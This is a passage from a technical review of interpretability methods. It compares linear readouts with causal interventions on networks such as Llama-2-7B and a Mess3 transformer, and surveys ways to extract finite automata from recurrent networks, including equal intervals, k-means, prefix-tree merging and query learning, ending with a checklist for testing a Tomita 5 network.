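They also studied Llama-2-7B, a language model, on 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit the model predicted gave the decade. They copied the component along a single direction from one person's prompt to another's, and measured how far the model's expected decade was from the source person's decade.

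| Network | Method | Readout error | Intervention error | Variance along the directions | Angle to DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mess3 transformer | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
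| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Mess3, the OLS readout was about 40 times as accurate as the ridge readout, but its intervention error was about 110 times as high. The OLS directions were almost at right angles to those that DAS found. On Llama-2-7B, the OLS intervention error was the same as with no intervention. Ridge and DAS halved it, which corresponds to reducing a typical error from 3.7 decades to about 2.6, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

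The cause is the way least squares sets its weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

w = cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance and n is the number of samples. OLS is the case λ = 0. A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, typically about σ/√n for a target with variance 1. Dividing by σ² gives an OLS weight of about 1/(σ√n), which grows as the direction gets quieter.

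With 8,000 samples, a useless direction gets a weight of about 0.01 if σ = 1 and about 1.1 if σ = 0.01. With λ = 10,000, the value that Emneby and colleagues selected for Llama-2-7B, the weight for σ = 0.01 falls to about 0.0001.

Large weights matter for steering because the smallest change that alters a readout is along its weights. With an OLS readout, this change is therefore concentrated in directions where the activations barely vary. A tiny step in these directions is enough to alter the readout, but the network may not respond at all. On Mess3, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the readout's squared weight. Layer normalisation may have produced this direction, since it subtracts the mean from each activation vector, which leaves one direction with no variation except rounding error. The Mess3 data covered every sequence of up to eight symbols,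 so sampling noise cannot explain the covariance, and Emneby and colleagues do not settle its origin.

I think it is easy to read too much into the OLS result. A direction's contribution to the readout's predictions depends on its squared weight multiplied by its variance, and this product is negligible for the direction that dominated the Mess3 weights. The readout's accuracy must therefore come mostly from other directions, some of which the network may well use. The ridge readout was still fairly accurate, and changing the belief along it gave nearly the right predictions, which supports this. The Mess3 transformer uses its belief, but the best-fitting readout did not show well how to change it.

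Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its intervention error, which favours ridge, but they compared only about a dozen values and fitted each readout without interventions. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction overlapped little with the top principal component, which had about 6,700 times its variance, so ridge did not succeed merely by using the most variable direction.

Testing a readout on new data does not reliably expose the problem. It did on Llama-2-7B, where the OLS error rose from 0.05 on the fitted prompts to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge error stayed near 0.28. On Mess3, the OLS readout was still about ten times as accurate as ridge on held-out sequences, but it had almost no effect on the network.

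These readouts use regression to predict continuous quantities, but an automaton's states are labels, so reading them out requires a classifier. Emneby and colleagues note that the theory does not cover logistic regression. It does extend to LDA with two states, because LDA then finds the same direction as OLS fitted to the labels 0 and 1. Muškardin and colleagues used logistic regression with a default penalty on large weights, which should make it less vulnerable. But they measured separability, not the effects of changing hidden states, so their 91% is not evidence that the network uses the states.

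### Networks without a single state

A transformer keeps a vector for every token at every layer and can access all of them through attention, so information does not have to pass through a single hidden state. Even if a readout finds the automaton's state at the latest token, the network may not carry that state forward. It could instead recompute the state from the input at the next token.

Grant and colleagues found that transformers with two layers recomputed the count from the input symbols at each step, on a task where GRUs and LSTMs kept a running count. In such a transformer, changing the count at one token could alter the output there without affecting later outputs. To test whether a transformer behaves like an automaton, an experimenter therefore has to follow the effect of a change over several later tokens.

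In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) intervened on discrete states in small transformers trained on sequences from a random process with four latent states and six symbols. X grouped the activation vectors into four clusters with k-means and matched each cluster to a latent state. To force a state, X replaced the vector at one position with the centre of that state's cluster, then measured how far the network's prediction diverged from the correct one for that state.

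When the symbols gave good information about the state, the right centre lowered the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, and a wrong one raised it to 0.938. With noisier symbols, the right centre lowered it from 0.385 to 0.188, and a wrong one gave 0.394. In the noisiest version the choice of centre no longer mattered, even though a linear readout still recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.78. Some of this decline in the centre's effect is unavoidable, since the correct prediction hardly depends on the state when all states emit similar symbols.

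The divergence that remained after forcing probably arises because the test requires the network to predict as if it were certain of the current state, and no history justifies that certainty. The process never moves to any one state with a probability above 70%, so a predictor that has not yet seen the current symbol can never be more than 70% sure of the state. For one of the four states the limit is 25%, so that state can never be the single most probable one. Four discrete states therefore only approximate what the network has to track, as with the three latent states of Mess3.

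*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies large language models on a task that a large finite automaton could solve. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists operations that add, remove or move objects. The model has to complete a sentence about one box. If it updated a record of all seven boxes as it read, a readout at the last token should be able to locate every object the text mentions.

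In CodeLlama-13B, linear readouts for this full record were less than 30% accurate, with chance at about 12%. Readouts for the contents of the box in question were nearly 90% accurate, with chance at 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information only after the question specifies the box. Their readouts could have missed a nonlinear record, but the model's mistakes support their conclusion.

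Tang and colleagues found these mistakes through an intervention. For a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", readouts could detect that the jar had left Box 2 at both the word "jar" and the box number, though they were more accurate at the number. The researchers then erased this information at each token separately. Erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar among the contents again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model apparently marks the object as removed without regard to the box.

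If that is right, an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 should make the model wrongly treat a hat in Box 3 as removed too. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark corrected about 60% of the errors. Someone relying on the more accurate readout, at the box number, would not have expected these errors.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave language models long sequences from random processes with latent states. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear readout could recover the correct belief about the latent state. The researchers then copied activations between runs whose most probable latent states differed, and checked whether the prediction changed to match. In a process with slowly changing states and noisy symbols, the belief was already easy to read in the first three layers, but copying even the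 whole vector there did not steer the prediction, probably because later layers attended to the earlier tokens, which the researchers had not changed. Copying at later layers did steer the prediction.

A belief could also be read out of OLMo-2-1B, but no intervention on it worked. This model predicted the sequences poorly. Copying the whole last-layer vector from another sequence can only reproduce the model's own prediction for that sequence, so the failure of this intervention means that the model's predictions do not follow the belief even without an intervention.

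Dai and colleagues also compared the belief with simpler quantities. A prediction from the last symbol alone was easy to read out in every setting, but changing it affected the output only when the last symbol nearly determined the latent state. Changing a prediction from the last few symbols had the strongest effect overall. The models therefore seem to approximate the belief from a window of recent input, much as contracting recurrent networks do before training. Recovering the belief with a readout does not show whether the network approximates it this way or updates a state step by step.

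### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS looks for the hypothesised variables in rotated coordinates, but nothing in the idea of an intervention requires a rotation. One could use any invertible map from the hidden state to new coordinates, swap values there and map the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. They assume that:

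- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings can;
- different inputs always produce different activation vectors at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Intuitively, the map can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables for it and put them in their reserved coordinates. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map can send this combination to any activation vector, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

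The assumption that different inputs produce different hidden states can fail for recurrent networks that have learned an automaton well. When histories merge, as in the networks of van Rossem and Saxe, their hidden states become the same or nearly so. Suppose a network for Tomita 5 had only four possible hidden states. An algorithm that counted the 0s modulo 4 would also solve the task, but no map could recover that count from the network's hidden states, because the histories 0 and 000 would have the same one. In practice, merged hidden states may still differ slightly, and a sufficiently intricate map could recover the count from these differences. Ruling this out would require adding noise.

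Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps. They used a task in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps matched the expected algorithm less well in the network's third layer, while nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy even in a network with random weights.

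They then used Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training, but the maps still aligned the algorithm with them. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, and suggests that much of the accuracy came from the map itself.

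The theorem is less damaging in practice because it guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs. In one experiment, the training and test sentences used different names, and interchange accuracy on the test sentences was low, so the map had learned facts about particular names. For a third algorithm, which copies the first object, the trained maps' interchange accuracy stayed at about 50%.

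### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

In 1988 Putnam argued that every physical system implements every finite automaton if any mapping from physical states to automaton states is allowed. Kolen and Pollack drew on this argument. For example, an automaton without inputs might pass through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes, while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states. If we define A as "the first or the third physical state" and B as "the second or the fourth", the rock has made all the automaton's transitions. John Searle gave a similar argument in 1992. A nearest-neighbour readout with one cell per hidden state likewise groups states after the fact to fit the labels.

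David Chalmers replied in *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* (1996) that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from states and on inputs that did not occur in its actual history. Interventions test this directly. Chalmers also replaced the automaton's single state with a list of components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the causal relations between the parts must match those between the components. Labelling the rock's successive states as wholes does not meet this condition.

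Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument because the matches it guarantees account for causes, hypothetical changes and separate components. These matches satisfy Chalmers's conditions because their components are parts of the remapped space, and those parts can be arbitrary mixtures of the original units.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives a strict definition of equivalence in which each component must be a set of actual units. A network and an algorithm are equivalent in this sense only if there is a set of neurons for which swaps give the algorithm's answer on every pair of inputs. This definition is too strict for most trained networks. Geiger and colleagues recall that an earlier search for the equality algorithm found no suitable sets of units, whereas a rotation revealed it.

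They themselves define implementation relative to a class of admissible maps. They accept even the unrestricted class as giving a minimal sense of implementation, because the map would in principle let us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that such a map need not explain anything. We observe only a sample of a network's behaviour and often can't specify its task completely, yet we want to predict what it will do on new inputs and after further training. A map that supports such predictions has to match how the network works.

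Suppose a network for a variant of Tomita 5 stores the parity of the 0s in one coordinate and the parity of the string's length in the other. A linear readout can still identify all four automaton states, but the parity of the 1s is the XOR of the two coordinates, so no single direction encodes it. A nonlinear map could still treat it as a variable. Flipping the length coordinate would change the parity of the 1s while keeping that of the 0s, and the network would respond correctly.

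Whether this network tracks the 1s separately therefore depends on which maps we allow. Unlike the nonlinear description, the linear one lets us predict what the network could learn if we retrained only its linear output layer. It could learn to give the parity of the 0s or of the length, but not the parity of the 1s.

### For and against linear maps

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, as most work on language models does. One justification is that each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the units in the current layer, so a network can use linearly encoded information without further processing. Another is that a linear map can't compute much by itself. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses a linear map, and cites Sutter and colleagues for the point that flexible maps make a successful match less informative.

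There is also some empirical support. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the interchange accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while the accuracy of an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout, even before the model had learned anything. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly, although some of the model's features need more than one dimension.

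But linear maps can have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues found that interchange accuracy with a linear map was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task too. They lean towards linear maps but admit that they can't justify the preference formally.

Linear maps can also miss variables that a network does use. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude, so several symbols could share the same line.

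The seven-unit ReLU network for the strings 010, 011, 100 and 101 is an even clearer case. After two symbols, its hidden states form an XOR pattern, so no linear map separates the state that leads to acceptance from the one that does not. Yet moving the hidden state from the corner for 01 to the corner for 00 changes the network's answer from accept to reject, just as the same change of state does in the automaton. If only linear maps were allowed, this network would not count as representing the two states, even though its behaviour depends only on which of them it is in.

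## How to read discrete states out of a network

Separability is most useful to someone who already has the automaton, because its states supply the labels needed to fit a linear readout. The 2023 result of 91% shows that suitable flat boundaries usually exist, but it doesn't give their locations, and clustering with one cluster per state almost never found them. Without the automaton, an extraction method therefore has to divide the hidden states by some other rule and work out the transitions between the resulting groups.

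### Equal intervals

The method that Omlin and Giles used cuts the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which divides the space of N units into q^N boxes. It then searches outwards from the start:

1. The box containing h₀ becomes the first state.
2. From that hidden state, the network reads each symbol in turn, and each result falls in some box.
3. A new box becomes a new state, and the first hidden state to reach it represents the whole box from then on. A box that the search has already visited only gains an incoming transition.
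4. The search stops when every state has a transition for every symbol. A state accepts if the network accepts at its representative.

In the worked example, dividing the range of each of two units into three intervals gives nine boxes. The search reaches six of them, and minimisation reduces these to the four-state automaton for Tomita 4, the language of strings that don't contain 000.

This partition assumes that evenly spaced thresholds on single units separate the states, and that one hidden state can stand for its whole box. Omlin and Giles chose q by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keeping the first automaton that classified every training string correctly. They tested this on 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state language. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks misclassified 4.59% and the chosen automata 0.02%. Automata extracted with larger q that also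 fitted the training strings misclassified 4.41%.

The chosen automata approximated the language very well, partly because the selection rule favours a simple machine that fits the training labels. But each figure is an average error against the language, so the automata must have disagreed with their networks on at least 4.5% of the long strings. When the training set had only 100 strings, the networks misclassified 47% of the long strings and the automata 37%, so extraction could not recover a rule that the networks had not learned.

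### Clusters joined by their most frequent transitions

K-means places its regions where the hidden states lie. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, clustered the hidden states of second-order networks and counted how often each symbol led from one cluster to another. They kept only the most frequent destination for each cluster and symbol, then minimised the resulting automaton. The method assumes that each convex cell around a cluster centre contains mostly hidden states that correspond to one automaton state. A few stray hidden states don't affect the result, because the less frequent destinations are discarded.

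For each Tomita language, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks and ran the extraction on each with every cluster count from 3 to 15, for 130 runs per language. On average, 75% of the runs gave an automaton with no errors on test strings of up to 15 symbols. The rate was 100% for Tomita 1 and 50% for Tomita 3. Twenty of the Tomita 3 runs were bound to fail because they had only three or four clusters and the language needs five states.

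Several automata outperformed the networks they were extracted from. After ten epochs of training, a Tomita 3 network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only 9% of strings with 200 symbols, while its automaton made no errors. A Tomita 4 network still classified fewer than 1% of the long strings correctly after 70 epochs, and its automaton also made no errors.

The Tomita 4 comparison is an easier test than it looks. Fewer than one in ten million random strings of 200 symbols contain no 000, so a machine that rejected everything would also score almost 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why two incorrect automata, which misclassified 7% and 2% of short strings, were still more accurate than their networks on longer ones. The automaton should reject a larger share of longer strings, and an incorrect one can still reject most of those.

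For Tomita 5, extraction did not help until the network had learned the language. The extracted automaton scored 67% up to epoch 750, while the network scored between 29% and 63%, and both scored 100% from epoch 800. An automaton can correct a network whose hidden states drift between the right regions on long strings, but only if the network has already formed those regions.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

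Merrill and Tsilivis avoid choosing a number of clusters. They start with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of a small set of strings, and label each state with the network's answer. They then merge two states if their answers agree and the cosine similarity of their hidden states, which compares the directions of the two vectors, is above 1 − κ. Finally, they minimise the resulting automaton.

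Their usual κ of 0.01 suits a network with 100 saturated tanh units, whose values are all close to −1 or 1. Two such vectors that differ in a single unit have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, which is just too low for the rule to merge them. In other networks the rule can merge states that should stay separate, because it ignores vector length, which some networks use to store information.

With 300 strings of ten symbols, the method found the correct automaton for Tomita 1 to 6 in all five runs. For Tomita 7 it succeeded in three of the five, with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters did equally well on the first six languages but averaged only 57% on Tomita 7. About 25 strings were enough for Tomita 5.

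Merrill and Tsilivis also found that extraction became easier when training continued after the network had reached perfect accuracy. A Tomita 6 network had the same accuracy after 2 and 20 epochs, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20. For most of the languages, the number of states before minimisation tended to fall with further training. This fits van Rossem and Saxe's account, in which hidden states with the same future merge during training.

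### Query learning

Dana Angluin's L-star algorithm (1987) defines states by behaviour instead of position. It keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, and fills each cell with the network's answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state. This is the same suffix readout that a network that behaves correctly is guaranteed to have, except that L-star adds suffixes as needed.

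The difficult part is deciding whether the automaton built from the table matches the network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, use a partition of the hidden states for this:

1. All hidden states start in one region.
2. The network and the proposed automaton read the same strings, and the procedure records which regions and automaton states occur together.
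3. If their answers differ on a string, that string goes back to Angluin's algorithm as a counterexample, and the table grows.
4. If one region occurs with two automaton states, the procedure finds a suffix that distinguishes those states and gives it to the network after both strings. If the network contradicts the automaton, this is another counterexample. If it agrees, the region is too coarse, and a support vector machine splits it with a curved boundary.
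5. The procedure stops when no conflicts remain.

For Tomita 5, suppose the hidden states after 0 and after 1 are in the same region, while the automaton puts them in OE and EO. The suffix 0 distinguishes these states because the automaton accepts 00 and rejects 10. If the network does the same, the region has to be split.

Starting from one region makes it easy to accept a tiny, wrong automaton. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split along ten coordinates at once and test extra strings before accepting an automaton. Without these precautions, the automata's average agreement with their networks fell to between 54% and 75% on random languages. Even with the precautions, agreement between the partition and the automaton does not prove that the network is equivalent to either.

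On the Tomita languages, the method extracted the correct automaton from each of seven GRUs in under a second. But this is weak evidence about the hidden states, because the partition was unnecessary. Angluin's algorithm also found all seven automata, in about ten seconds per language, when Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples only among random strings.

They also compared three methods on the same networks. The table gives averages over ten random languages, each with ten states and three symbols, for two-layer networks with a hidden size of 100. They measured agreement with the network on strings of 1,000 symbols.

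| Method | States, LSTM | Agreement, LSTM | States, GRU | Agreement, GRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two equal intervals per unit | 83,402 | Only 2% of strings covered | 103,488 | Only 6% of strings covered |
| k-means, up to 31 clusters | 12.0 | 74% | 10.5 | 94% |
| Query learning | 23.4 | 99% | 23.3 | 100% |

The interval method reached its 500-second limit with most transitions still missing. K-means did much better on GRUs than on LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues don't explain why, but GRUs also had the clearest clusters in the 2023 study. Query learning matched the networks most closely, but its automata had more than twice as many states as the languages required. Some of the extra states may reproduce small mistakes in the networks, since the method builds very large automata when a network has generalised imperfectly.

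That sensitivity is useful for finding mistakes. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses correctly classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but extraction quickly showed that it misclassified "25.net". For a network trained on aⁿbⁿ, the extracted automata kept growing and covered n up to 20 when time ran out. A network that counts should produce this growth, which can't be seen from the last automaton alone.

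### Flat cuts and newer tests

In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud replace the curved boundaries with flat ones. When two hidden states h₁ and h₂ need different regions, they cut the space along the hyperplane halfway between the two, perpendicular to h₂ − h₁. After several cuts, each region is a convex polyhedron, and one automaton state may correspond to many regions. The method therefore assumes piecewise linear separability in the general sense.

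They tested it on 27 languages, with one LSTM and one GRU of 16 units for each. The extracted automata fully matched 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs on strings of up to 15 symbols, or up to 10 for languages with three symbols. Curved cuts were significantly slower and brought no clear gain in accuracy. Starting from k-means clusters required fewer cuts but saved no time overall.

The LSTMs needed few regions. They used two for the two states of Tomita 1, five for the five states of Tomita 3 and twelve for the five states of Tomita 7. These numbers may not be the smallest possible, because they depend on the order in which conflicts appear and on when the procedure stops. In one failed extraction, the partition had too few regions. The LSTM was 99% accurate on the language in which the fifth symbol from the end must be 1, but the extracted automaton agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of strings.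 The partition had 17 regions and the extracted automaton had 28 states, while the correct automaton has 32, so the search probably ran out of time before it could distinguish all the states.

The Tomita 5 result shows that an automaton can have the right number of states and still be wrong. Both networks were only 83% accurate, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues extracted a four-state automaton that perfectly matched each one. These automata had as many states as the correct one, but they accepted every string in the language and an equal number outside it. A machine that accepted all strings of even length would get the same scores, so the networks had probably learned little more than whether the length was even. That takes two states, and the other two may handle exceptions too rare to affect the rounded figures.

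Umili and Capobianco, in *DeepDFA*, independently tested the query-learning method of Weiss and colleagues, running it five times on each Tomita language. It found the right number of states every time except on Tomita 6, where the average was 170.6 states instead of 3. The reported standard deviation of 374.7 matches four correct runs and one with 841 states, so this looks like a single failure. The method did worse on larger random automata. With 30 states and three symbols, the extracted automata averaged 373 states and classified 62% of test strings correctly. These scores compare the extracted automata with the target language, not with the networks, so some of the error may come from the networks.

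Umili and Capobianco instead train a network that turns into an automaton. Its hidden state is a list of probabilities over possible states, and reading a symbol multiplies this list by that symbol's matrix of transition probabilities. During training, a falling "temperature" pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, until the matrices are the automaton's transition table. On the same 30-state languages, the best five of ten runs averaged 100% accuracy and 28 states. This removes the need for extraction, but it does not help explain an existing network.

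All these methods try every symbol from every state they find, which is impossible when the inputs are real numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large and infinite alphabets.

### What minimisation can repair

A state can safely have several regions, because minimisation merges them if the transitions between regions are right. Suppose a network for Tomita 5 has one cluster for each of the eight transitions, as in the hand-built network of Muškardin and colleagues. The two clusters for OE both reject. From either cluster, a 0 leads to the same cluster for EE and a 1 leads to the same cluster for OO. Every continuation therefore gives the same result from both, so minimisation merges them. It also merges the other three pairs, which leaves the four-state automaton. In the Tomita 2 example of Merrill and Tsilivis, a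 strict threshold left eleven states, which minimisation reduced to the correct two (they don't count the state for strings that have already broken the rule).

Minimisation cannot divide a region that mixes two states. If OE and EO share a region, keeping only the more frequent destination for each symbol makes the table deterministic but wrong for the hidden states that go elsewhere, so Ginn and colleagues split mixed clusters first. Starting with too many regions is therefore safer than starting with too few, as long as each region contains enough hidden states to show where its transitions lead.

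### Isolated errors and lasting errors

A readout and an extracted automaton can have the same error rate per step and still differ greatly in reliability. The readout is computed from the network's current hidden state at each step. An error at step 40 doesn't affect the network, and the readout can be right again at step 41. A readout with 99% accuracy is wrong on one step in a hundred on average, however long the string is.

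An extracted automaton that runs without the network computes each state from its own previous state, so an error can carry forward. If each transition is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct transitions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The readout has the same chance of an error-free run, but its errors do not carry forward.

How long the automaton's errors last depends on the language. If the state is just the last symbol, the next symbol corrects any error. In Tomita 5, a wrong parity stays wrong until another error reverses it. If each error leads to one of the three wrong states at random, the automaton is in the right state after 100 steps in 45% of runs, compared with 99% for the readout.

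Real extraction errors are rarely independent. A random string uses each of the eight transitions in the Tomita 5 table on about one step in eight, so one wrong entry would affect far more than 1% of steps. In a larger automaton, a wrong entry might be used only once in a hundred steps, but it would always cause errors on the same strings. A test on random strings can easily miss such an entry, which is a reason to search for counterexamples as well.

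### Checking a network for Tomita 5

Suppose someone claims that a trained network represents the four states of Tomita 5. The following checks go from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. **Accuracy for each state.** Measure the network's answers separately for strings that end in EE, OE, EO and OO. If it accepts most strings in OO, it may be tracking only the length, and there is no reason to expect four states.

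2. **New strings.** Divide the data by string, not by hidden state. Strings with the same opening share hidden states, so assign each of the 64 possible six-symbol openings to either fitting or testing, and test only on hidden states from the sixth symbol onwards. Then fit a linear readout. If it is perfect on the fitting data but poor on the test data, its boundaries fit the sample and not the states.

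3. **Longer strings.** Apply the same readout to strings of 100 and 1,000 symbols. If both the readout and the network fail, the hidden states are probably drifting out of their regions. If only the readout fails, the network may still separate the states with boundaries that the short strings did not reveal. Run any extracted automaton alone on these strings too, and compare it with the network and the language separately. An automaton that matches only the language is a good grammar but a poor description of the network.

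4. **Regions and margins.** A successful linear readout uses four regions. If it fails, allow more regions and report how many are needed, both before and after minimisation. Needing nearly as many regions as hidden states would mean that the partition merely memorises the sample. Also report the smallest distance from a hidden state to a boundary, compared with the usual spread within a state. A very small margin means that slight noise could change the readout's answer, so add noise while the network runs to see whether its own answers change too.

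5. **Baselines.** Fit the same kind of readout to an untrained network of the same shape, and to the last few input symbols alone. On strings of varied length, the last few symbols should do no better than about 25%, and knowing whether the length is even raises this to 50%. If the untrained network does as well as the trained one, the architecture may explain the separation. If the trained network stays near 50%, it has probably learned only the parity of the length.

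6. **Interventions.** Take a hidden state in OE, change only the part that should carry the two parities so that the readout gives EO, and let the network continue. It should now accept after a 1 and reject after a 0, the reverse of what it would have done. If nothing changes, the readout may rely on information that the network doesn't use, or the change may have been too small to cross the network's own boundary. Try larger changes, and values copied from real runs, before deciding between the two. If the answers change but don't follow the automaton, the intervention has disturbed something else, or the network's states are not the four that the readout assumes.
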